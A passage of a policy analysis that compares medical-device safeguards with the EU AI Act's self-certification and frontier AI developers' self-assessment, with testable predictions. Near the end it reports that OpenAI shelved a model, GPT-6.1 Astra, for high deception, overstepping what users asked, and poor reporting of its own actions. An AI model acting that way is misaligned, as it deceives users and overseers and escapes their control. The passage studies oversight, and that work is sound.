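The program achieves the 32.9% reduction by rejecting 34 of the 103 devices that makers later recalled. Part of this reduction comes from letting fewer devices onto the market. The recall rate is 7.8% among the 879 remaining devices, compared with 10.3% among all devices, a drop of about 24%. The program also rejects 87 devices that were never recalled, more than two for each recalled device it stops. Zhalechian and colleagues consider this acceptable because doctors can usually turn to an equivalent product. But the simulation counts every rejected device's recall as avoided, even though the replacement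 could be recalled too.

All of the safety benefit in the simulation comes from rejections. The researchers knew only about devices that the FDA had cleared, so they assumed the committee would clear every device sent to it, as the FDA had. This assumption is cautious, since reviewers with a risk score might catch more problems. But the study therefore does not test whether flagging a submission for closer review prevents recalls, even though flagging would be the easiest use of the score for the FDA to adopt. Rejecting a device because it resembles recalled devices would be much harder to defend under a law that bases clearance only on equivalence.

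Predicting recalls would also be harder in real use than in the test. Zhalechian and colleagues split their data at random, so the program was trained on devices submitted in the same years as the ones it was tested on. The FDA would have to predict recalls of future products. Makers could also learn what raises the score and lower it by citing different predicates, without changing the product. The score may also partly reflect scrutiny rather than danger. American devices get higher risk scores, perhaps partly because they are watched more closely. A poorly monitored maker could therefore get a lower risk score than a careful one.

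A fairer trial would give risk scores to a random half of the FDA's reviewers, then compare the problems each half found and the later recalls of the devices it reviewed.

### The safeguards ranked

The list below ranks safeguards by how well the evidence can show an effect on harm, so a useful safeguard can rank low if nobody has measured its effect.

| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | What it found | Status |
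|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Review matched to risk | Comparison of changes over time in 68 reclassified device types and similar types | Ending 510(k) review for old, low-risk types did not increase serious reports; replacing PMA with 510(k) may have | In use |
| 2 | FDA approval compared with EU notified bodies | Adjusted comparison of 309 devices | Nearly three times the hazard of alerts and recalls for devices approved first in the EU; effects of assessor, standard and delay mixed together | In use; EU rules since tightened |
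| 3 | Factory inspections | Adjusted comparison of inspection results and later recalls | A good result from a new investigator predicted 31% lower risk; effect of inspecting unknown | In use |
| 4 | Registries | Individual cases, chiefly the ASR hip | Early warning, but slow action by others | In use for some implants |
| 5 | Trials ordered after harm | History of hips and mesh | Products left the market or proved acceptable; injuries prevented unknown | In use |
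| 6 | Private 510(k) reviewers | No known comparison with similar FDA-reviewed devices | Unknown | In use |
| 7 | Unique device codes | No known measure of injuries prevented | Unknown | Partly in use |
| 8 | Rotation of inspectors | Projection from past inspections | About 20% fewer recalls, or 8% by a rough check | **Proposed, never tested** |
| 9 | Algorithm that sorts submissions | Simulation on past clearances | A third of recalled devices rejected, along with many sound ones | **Proposed, never tested in use** |
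| 10 | Advice on choosing predicates | Links between predicates and recalls | No estimate of the advice's effect | **Draft, never tested** |
| 11 | Liability insurance for small makers | Smaller safety gains at small companies after deregulation | No estimate of the insurance's effect | **Proposed, never tested** |

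## What does the record predict for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act?

Of the safeguards for medical devices, matching review before sale to a product's risk has the best evidence behind it. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, will nevertheless let developers of most types of high-risk AI systems decide alone whether they have met its requirements. The Act requires them to manage risks, check their data, test accuracy and keep a technical file.

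### Who assesses what

*Annex III* of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as face recognition in public places
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity and road traffic
- education, including admissions and marking
- employment, including hiring, promotion and dismissal
- essential services, including credit scores, public benefits, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
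- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

*Article 43* of the Act sets out who checks a high-risk system. In every area except biometrics, the developer uses internal control, the Act's name for self-certification. A developer of a biometric system can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

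AI can also be high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it affects the safety of one. In either case, the product law must already require a third-party assessment. Diagnostic software usually qualifies because EU device law sends most of it to a notified body. The Act does not add a notified body where device law had none.

Very similar products can fall under different procedures. Annex III includes software that ranks emergency calls or emergency patients. Such a program follows the medical device procedure if it is also a device that needs a notified body, but its developer certifies it alone if it is not a device, even though a wrong ranking could kill somebody in either case.

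The Act's treatment of medical devices may also change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices to Section B of the Act's list of regulated products, where few of the Act's rules apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved machinery there but left medical devices in Section A. It also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product laws that protect people equally well can apply in place of the Act's requirements. After either change, notified bodies would still review diagnostic software under device law, but they might no longer check it against all of the Act's requirements.

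Developers also make the initial decision on whether an Annex III system is high-risk. The Act exempts a listed system if it doesn't profile people and poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer writes down its reasons, which authorities can request, and registers the system. The public entry has to name the condition the developer relies on, but it doesn't have to explain why the system meets that condition.

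### The developer's three checks

*Annex VI* sets out internal control in three steps. A company that sells software for scoring job applications, for example, first verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing, data and complaints, meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical file to assess whether the software itself complies, including on accuracy and human oversight. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the file. If the file describes yearly bias checks, the monitoring plan must include them.

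The company then signs a declaration of conformity under its "sole responsibility", according to the original Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). Once the company has added the CE mark and registered the software in an EU database, it can start selling.

None of these steps requires a company to repeat a test or to have staff who did not build the product do the checking. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not set a number. A company could decide in good faith that a test on one employer's past applicants was enough, and it could then sell the software without anyone outside the company having to agree.

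A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after sale, changes the developer planned in its original file do not count as substantial. This exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that under internal control the developer approves its own plan.

### Later dates and missing standards

These rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament had backed the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the amendment, the main reasons for the delay were that the standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not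 ready in time. The Commission had also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk, as Digital Watch reported in *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and most of the standards missed the next one too. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the second deadline as August 2025, while a presentation published by the Council of the EU gives it as August 2026. By October 2026, one harmonised standard was in place and the rest were still in development.

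That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took legal effect on 14 October. Authorities presume that a developer who follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements it covers. EN 18286 therefore helps with the first step of internal control, but no harmonised standard yet covers how accurate a hiring tool should be or how to test it for bias. A good quality system is only indirect evidence of a good product. Audits of PIP's quality system did not expose its fraud, and even an honest company can follow careful procedures and still run too small a test.

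The delay affects developers unevenly. Without a full set of standards or Commission specifications, a notified body must assess every biometric system. Hiring tools still go through internal control, so their developers have less guidance but face no additional scrutiny.

*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in a consultation of members and stakeholders. Comments from that consultation wait for the next version, so the first version could contain faults that somebody has already pointed out. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, that it reviews each standard before giving it legal effect. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published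 on 27 November, the Ombudsman still called for more openness. Openness matters because, before a system is sold, the standards may be the only outside judgement of how much testing is enough.

Older systems may never have to comply with the rules. A developer that lawfully sells or puts into service even one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling that type and model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. American law made a similar allowance for medical devices in 1976, but the AI Act does not let new products qualify by resembling the old ones. The Act's allowance still gives developers a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning a product, even when a redesign would make it safer.

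### A hiring tool and a diagnostic tool

The table shows how the amended rules apply to two products. One ranks job applicants, and the other checks scans for cancer and needs assessment by a notified body under device law.

| | Hiring tool | Diagnostic tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act requirements apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028, in addition to device law |
| Who sees the evidence before sale | The developer | The developer and a notified body |
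| Public entry in the EU's AI database | Yes | No; device law has its own database |
| Who can demand the evidence after sale | A national market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office in some cases | Usually the national authority for medical devices |
| Who can order withdrawal | The same authority, under the AI Act | The same authority, generally under device law |

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises a hiring tool if the same company or group also developed the general-purpose model behind it. A national authority supervises the same tool if a start-up builds it on another company's model.

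The Commission's *Annex VIII* requires the public database entry for a hiring tool to include a description of the system, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use, but not a test report. The instructions must state the accuracy that the developer tested for, so outsiders may see this figure without learning how many applicants it came from or who they were. Entries for some security-relevant systems are visible only to supervisors, according to the Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that only Annex III systems have to register, which is why AI medical devices are not in this database.

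Under *Article 74* of the Act, authorities can obtain a high-risk system's full documentation and the data sets used to train and test it. They can also demand the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other methods have failed. An authority could therefore rerun a developer's tests, which an FDA reviewer working from a 510(k) file often cannot do.

An authority must investigate if it has good reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system is non-compliant, the Commission's *Article 79* requires the authority to order the developer to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the developer does not act, the authority can take the system off its national market. These powers are strong, but by the time an authority first uses them on a hiring tool, the tool may already have scored thousands of people.

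### Predictions for self-certified systems

Other things being equal, weaknesses that survived FDA review should be at least as common under internal control. But the Act requires some testing of every high-risk system, while most 510(k) devices need no clinical data. The predictions below are for hiring, education and credit systems under internal control. Researchers could check them at the end of 2029, after two years of the new rules. The thresholds are rough because they are based on figures for medical devices.

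| Prediction | Basis in the device record | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Most public entries will not give both the size and the source of the test data | Makers of AI-enabled devices did not specify the design of 259 of 505 reported clinical studies | Most entries give both |
| Fewer than one technical file in ten will include a test on new people in real use | Makers reported a prospective or randomised study for 53 of 903 AI-enabled devices (6%) | A random audit finds such tests in a tenth of files or more |
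| Developers will find the fault behind at least nine in ten recorded corrections | Makers identified the problem in 96% of device recalls | Authorities or other outsiders find more than a tenth |
| A few products will account for most incident reports | Two products accounted for 63% of adverse event reports about AI-enabled devices | Reports are spread over many products |
| Most recorded faults will be easy to see, such as lost data or crashes | Low sensitivity was the stated reason for recalling one of 40 AI-enabled devices | Biased or inaccurate scores make up most recorded faults |

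Testing the second prediction requires an authority's help, because technical files are not public. A random sample of 200 files would be enough to estimate a share to within about seven percentage points.

The last prediction is the most worrying, because unfair scores can do great harm without anyone noticing. Developers must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days of learning of them. But somebody has to detect the breach first. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of qualified men for interview and 27% of equally qualified women. A rejected woman can't detect that gap from her own result. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, an employer would need about 3,550 qualified applicants of each sex. Few employers have that many for similar jobs, so the developer, which could combine data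 from all its customers, may be the only party able to find the problem. If the developer doesn't look, the first evidence will probably come from a lawsuit, a journalist or an academic audit, perhaps years after the tool went on sale.

Some mistakes may never be discovered. A missed cancer usually is, once the patient falls ill, but a bank that rejects a reliable borrower never learns that the borrower would have repaid. It sees the defaults among people it accepted, so it can discover more easily that its software is too generous than that it is too harsh. Likewise, an employer never learns that an applicant it didn't meet would have done the job well. Nobody can measure this kind of error directly unless somebody deliberately accepts a sample of the people the software would reject, or finds out how they did elsewhere.

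Diagnostic tools may therefore have more recorded recalls than hiring tools even if they are better tested, just as PMA devices had a higher recall rate than 510(k) devices. Few withdrawals among self-certified systems would be poor evidence that self-certification works. Random audits that apply the same tests to both kinds of product would allow a fairer comparison.

### The case for internal control and the case against

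The original Act justifies internal control mainly on practical grounds. According to its recitals, the reasons set out before the articles, professional certifiers' experience is in product safety, while Annex III systems pose different kinds of risk. An engineer who can certify a lift, for example, may not know how to assess software that marks exams. The recitals therefore limit third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase".

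Assessors would also be scarce. If developers wanted to sell 5,000 Annex III systems and each assessment took 30 working days, the work would require nearly 700 full-time assessors for a year. With only 100 assessors, the last systems would wait almost seven years, and some useful ones might never reach the market. Notified bodies also charge fees, which burden small companies most. Their approval doesn't guarantee safety either, since devices approved first in Europe had more alerts and recalls than those approved first in the United States.

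Rogers's results for old, low-risk devices that no longer needed 510(k) clearance partly support the defence. But legislators put hiring and credit software on the Annex III list because they considered it risky, and much of it uses recent technology. Rogers attributed those results to fear of lawsuits, which is weaker when the people harmed don't know that software treated them unfairly.

Defenders can also point to the fines, which for developers that break the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Whether these fines make developers test properly depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a good validation study costs €300,000 and a company expects a €5 million fine if an authority finds that it skipped the study. If authorities catch 2% of such companies, the expected fine is €100,000, and skipping the study saves money.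 Authorities would have to catch 6% for the expected fine to equal the cost of the study. Reputation and lawsuits add to the pressure to test, but the 2026 amendment lowered the maximum fine for some companies. Small firms already faced whichever limit was lower, and the amendment extended this to "small mid-caps", the next size up. For a company in that group with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €3 million.

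The EU's data protection authorities opposed the basic design of the Commission's draft in a 2021 joint opinion, arguing that a third party should generally assess high-risk AI before sale. The device record supports part of their argument, because FDA reviewers regularly found gaps in evidence that experienced makers had considered adequate. The record does not show that private assessors paid by the developer would find the same gaps.

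The Act lets the Commission extend third-party assessment to the other seven areas of Annex III without a new law, unless the Parliament or the member states object. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Incident reports will not show how well internal control has worked if most unfair scores go unnoticed. The Commission could learn more by having notified bodies assess a random sample of self-certified systems soon after release and counting how many those bodies would have refused.

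## What does the record predict for frontier developers that assess their own models?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, write many of their own requirements, whereas a company that certifies a hiring tool under the EU AI Act must meet requirements that legislators wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, each publish a framework that describes which dangers the company tests for, how it judges the results and who makes the decisions. The EU and California now expect developers to have such frameworks, but they let the company decide whether to release a model.

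### From test results to release

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. It addresses severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI has defined tiers of capability for each risk. For example, a model reaches the second tier for weapons if it helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 would.

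Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests with warning levels it set in advance. It also considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". When it could not rule out that a model had reached a new tier, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had. According to OpenAI's update on its older Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and publishes details when the model launches.

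OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts in this process but does not have to. The company is still developing a way to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and it expects monitoring after release to work better for this risk than testing before release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, learn of it afterwards. Their approval is required only if the decision depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models pose similar risks.

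Arguing from marginal risk is much like citing a competitor's device as the predicate. It has the same weakness that the Institute of Medicine found in 510(k), because a new product can match an older one that nobody has shown to be safe. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk and by requiring the extra approval.

Device makers also run their own tests, but an FDA reviewer judges the results, whereas a frontier developer judges its own.

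### The EU's version of a predicate

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains an explicit predicate rule for frontier models. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

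The Code reduces a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale dangers such as the four that OpenAI lists. The table compares the conditions for reduced duties with those for substantial equivalence.

| | 510(k) substantial equivalence | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
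|---|---|---|
| What can serve as the reference | Almost any device ever legally on the US market, unless the FDA or a court has ruled it out | A model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or one that has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office |
| Known problems with the reference | A voluntary recall does not rule it out | It loses its status if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable |
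| Knowledge of the reference | It can be a competitor's product | The developer needs "sufficient visibility" into its design, capabilities and safeguards |
| Use | Same intended use | No "materially different systemic risk scenario" |
| Technology | Differences must raise no different question of safety or effectiveness | No known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk materially |
| Performance | At least as safe and effective as the predicate | Scores on light-weight benchmarks no higher than the reference's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk |
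| Who decides | An FDA reviewer, before sale | The developer |

A new device must perform at least as well as its predicate, whereas a new model must not be noticeably more capable than its reference, because greater capability can make a model more dangerous. A developer can therefore use the rule for a smaller or cheaper model, or for a minor update, but not for a large advance.

The Code also handles a bad reference better than American device law does. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, while a 510(k) maker has no such deadline. Most of the predicate recalls in the study by Kadakia and colleagues came after the newer device was on sale, and a rule like the Code's would have forced makers to recheck those devices. Six months is still a long time for a model that millions of people may be using.

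It is less clear whether the Code prevents long chains of comparisons. A reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code. This could be read to mean that a model that used the shortcut cannot serve as a reference for the next one, so every chain would have a single link. But a developer could argue that its model completed every part of the assessment that applied to it. Congress allowed long chains for medical devices in 1990, but the AI Office could prevent them under the Code by rejecting that argument.

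Small tests can also make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose a reference model answers 50% of a benchmark's questions correctly and the new model's true score is 58%. With 200 questions for each model, a standard comparison would miss the difference nearly two-thirds of the time. The Code calls for developers to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors like this, but sets no minimum benchmark size.

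### What the shortcut removes

A developer that uses the rule still has to carry out its own risk assessment. The European Commission's Code excuses it from four other duties:

- having independent outsiders test the model before release
- giving outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with few safeguards
- updating its report every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk
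- publishing a summary of the report

These exemptions mostly remove the outside scrutiny that 510(k) review provides. The gaps FDA reviewers found in experienced makers' files suggest this scrutiny is worth keeping.

The defence of the Code's approach is that good evaluators are scarce. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a single team would need at least 200 business days to test ten minor updates one after another. That team might do more good by studying one new, more capable model. This argument is reasonable if the updates are minor, but the developer alone decides whether they are before release.

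The AI Office learns the reasons only around the time of release, or later. A developer normally has to provide its full report by the day the model goes on the market, but it can have up to 15 more business days if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. In the meantime, it has to send an interim report that explains why the risks are acceptable but can leave out the detailed case for treating the model as similarly safe. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before anyone outside the company sees that case.

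Another comparison in the Code is easier to defend. The Code exempts a model from security duties if it is less capable than a model that anyone can already download. Stealing the exempt model would give a criminal little that was not already freely available, however dangerous the downloadable model is.

### Thresholds for a new assessment

OpenAI has written the Code's rule into its own framework. Every six months, it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. When it releases an updated model, it may run "lighter-touch model evaluations" and use them to decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new report.

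Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models. Between reports, it promises a separate analysis of a new public model only if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also expects to analyse similar models as a group. These rules govern what Anthropic publishes, and the company may still test smaller updates internally.

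Neither company defines "materially" or "significantly" numerically. The FDA's rule for modified devices is similarly vague, but a device maker that interprets it too leniently risks selling a device without the required clearance.

Anthropic's wording allows some drift. Suppose that "significantly" means 10% better on some measure and that each release is 8% better than the last. If Anthropic compares each release with the model in its latest Risk Report, the second release will trigger an analysis. But an analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, can also set the point of comparison. If every small release comes with one, that point moves each time and no release crosses the threshold. Because Risk Reports are regular, this drift can continue for at most six months without a full report, whereas a chain of medical devices can run for decades.

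More companies may adopt the shortcut. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, included a section on "similarly safe or safer models" in a sample framework that developers can copy. It cautioned that the sample does not necessarily represent its ideal framework.

The FDA rejected a related idea when it turned down Harrison.ai's petition to accept one clearance as assurance about a maker's next radiology product. The Code is stricter than the petition because it requires some evidence about the new model itself. But the FDA could still have refused a maker's first product under the petition, while no regulator had to approve the first model in an AI developer's line.

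### Who can block a release

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. OpenAI uses the same framework for this law and for the EU Code. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws let the state seek penalties from violators, but neither requires developers to get anyone's approval before releasing a model.

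These state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at differences between state laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says these differences create an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime."

An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government would use the time to look for national security risks, but participation is voluntary, Newsday (2026) reported. The resulting framework was still secret in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)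 called for its publication, so outsiders cannot tell what the government tests or what it does when a model fails.

The government has nevertheless forced a developer to withdraw models, as Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. So officials can stop a model if they are determined to. But an FDA reviewer has to apply a published test to every submission and explain a refusal, and AI developers have no comparable test to prepare for.

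The newest check is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies committed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies had agreed to a set of deadlines. By 31 December, each company has to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each has to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, however, and sets no date by which the auditors have to finish their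 work.

The table compares these measures as of December 2026.

| Measure | What outsiders see before release | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office sees the developer's framework; the report on the model can arrive on release day or later | No approval needed; under the AI Act, the Commission can later ask for a model's restriction or withdrawal and fine a developer that does not comply |
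| California law | The published framework | No; the state can seek penalties |
| New York law, from January 2027 | The published framework | No; the state can seek penalties |
| US pre-release access | The government can examine the model if the developer agrees | Not under the June order; the Commerce Department has used export controls to force a withdrawal |
| White House accord | Whatever the company shows the auditor it hires | No |

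The accord's auditors will resemble the EU's notified bodies, because the companies they audit choose and pay them. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the developer, and an auditor that earned most of its income from one AI company would fail that test. It also matters whether the auditors examine the models or, like PIP's notified body, only the companies' procedures and paperwork. Anthropic already plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its policy, but this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

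### A cancelled launch and three dismissals

On 28 September 2026, the day before the companies signed the accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI considered its level of deception high, and the model tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on a test of staying within authorised limits and on another of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

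This is evidence in favour of self-assessment. OpenAI used its own tests to find a fault and gave up a product that it expected to use in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, although no regulator had told it to. Device makers also hold products back, but often because they expect the FDA to refuse them. OpenAI had introduced other strict checks too, including, for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, an alignment test that could block even internal use.

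It is only one case, though, and an unusual one. OpenAI was under close political scrutiny that week, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the cancellation before the company confirmed it. Outsiders cannot tell whether earlier models would have met the same pass mark. If OpenAI published the scores and the pass mark for every model, including the ones it cancels, outsiders could check whether the pass mark stays the same.

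The episode also shows a weakness in the Code's shortcut. GPT-6.1 Astra could not have qualified as similarly safe, because OpenAI knew that it behaved worse than its predecessor. But the condition covers only differences that the developer knows about or has good reason to suspect. A developer that ran light-weight tests of capability and skipped the tests of honesty might not have known. The Code generally requires thorough evaluations, so skipping those tests would be a breach if they were relevant to the risk, but the breach could easily go unnoticed without an outside evaluator.

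Some of OpenAI's safeguards, like many for medical devices, came after something had gone wrong. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company imposed stricter security on its work with Astra and other cyber models after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was also responding to early signs that Astra might reach the company's highest tier of cyber capability, so the measures were partly preventive.

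On 9 October, 11 days after confirming the cancellation, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

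The public facts do not settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information, even from an evaluator it works with. But the dismissals may affect other employees the same way whatever the reasons. Nearly all device recalls depend on people inside the company who notice a fault and report it. The three researchers said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, outside evaluators will hear less, and the next model like GPT-6.1 Astra will be harder to stop.

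The Code is of limited help here. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy company culture is that the company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities, but METR is not an authority.

### Predictions for frontier models

The best-supported finding about devices is that makers tend to produce evidence when somebody demands it. Both the missing clinical studies and the FDA's requests for more data suggest this. By this reasoning, most models that qualify for the Code's shortcut will go on sale without independent evaluation. The AI Office can check this at the end of 2027 from the reports it receives. The prediction will have failed if more than half of those models had outside tests.

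Anthropic's Risk Reports provide a second test of the prediction. The company's policy requires full outside review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The Trust has had that power since April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). The company says it is working towards regular outside review. It should publish between two and four Risk Reports in 2027. If outsiders fully review most of them without the policy requiring it, that will count against the prediction.

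The prediction of drift has weaker support because no device study measured performance from one generation to the next. Drift is also less likely where developers have a fixed standard, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a similar baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Tests of behaviour seem more exposed to drift. Campus Technology reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement is relative to the previous model and does not establish how much misbehaviour is acceptable.

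If drift carries over from devices, at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will have a flagship model at the end of 2028 that is less honest or less likely to stay within its limits than its flagship of two years earlier, even though the company never reported any release as materially worse. To test this, researchers would need to choose the tasks now and keep access to the old models. The prediction will be wrong if all three companies' newest models do at least as well on those tasks as the old ones, or if one company's models get worse but the company reported the decline at the time.

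Commercial pressure is the hardest finding to test, because motives are rarely visible. Money may have influenced how DePuy and Philips handled their faulty products, but neither case proves it. Frontier developers have been more open about the influence of competitors. Since 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

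Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may be true, but a device maker could say the same about withdrawing a faulty pump while competitors sold worse ones. A regulator removes the problem by applying one rule to everybody. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided whether each developer's safety arguments were adequate. That would be much closer to FDA review than the present system is.

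If competition weakens self-imposed rules, developers will loosen their conditions for release more often than they tighten them. Policies change often enough to test this. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes have tightened the rules, including one that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. Reviewers could classify all the changes that the six accord companies make in 2027 and 2028, without knowing which company made each one. The prediction would be wrong if most of the changes tightened the conditions for release.

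Pressure could also affect the auditors. An auditor that wants to keep its client has reason to check procedures instead of repeating the tests on the model, because checking procedures seldom leads to a cancelled launch. The experience with PIP suggests that most of the accord's first audits will be limited to procedures. This prediction will be wrong if, by the end of 2027, auditors at three or more of the six companies have rerun important safety tests and published the results.

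## Where does the comparison between devices and frontier AI fail?

The predictions for frontier developers are based on the device record, so they assume that AI models fail in roughly the way medical devices do. Some differences between the two make these predictions too pessimistic, but the most serious ones make them too optimistic.

### A stated use and an open-ended one

FDA reviewers judge a device against its stated use, such as finding lung nodules, but a general model is not limited to a stated use. A developer that tested 1,000 uses of a model on 300 cases each, the median for AI-enabled devices, would need 300,000 cases, and its customers would still find uses it had not thought of. Device makers with only one use to test often left gaps in their evidence, so the device record understates how hard it is to test a general model.

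The product that a regulator would approve is also hard to define, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?*. Customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or connect it to tools that let it act on its own, and either change can alter its risks. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients with a hip implant because they all received much the same product. Reports about thousands of modified versions of a model are harder to combine.

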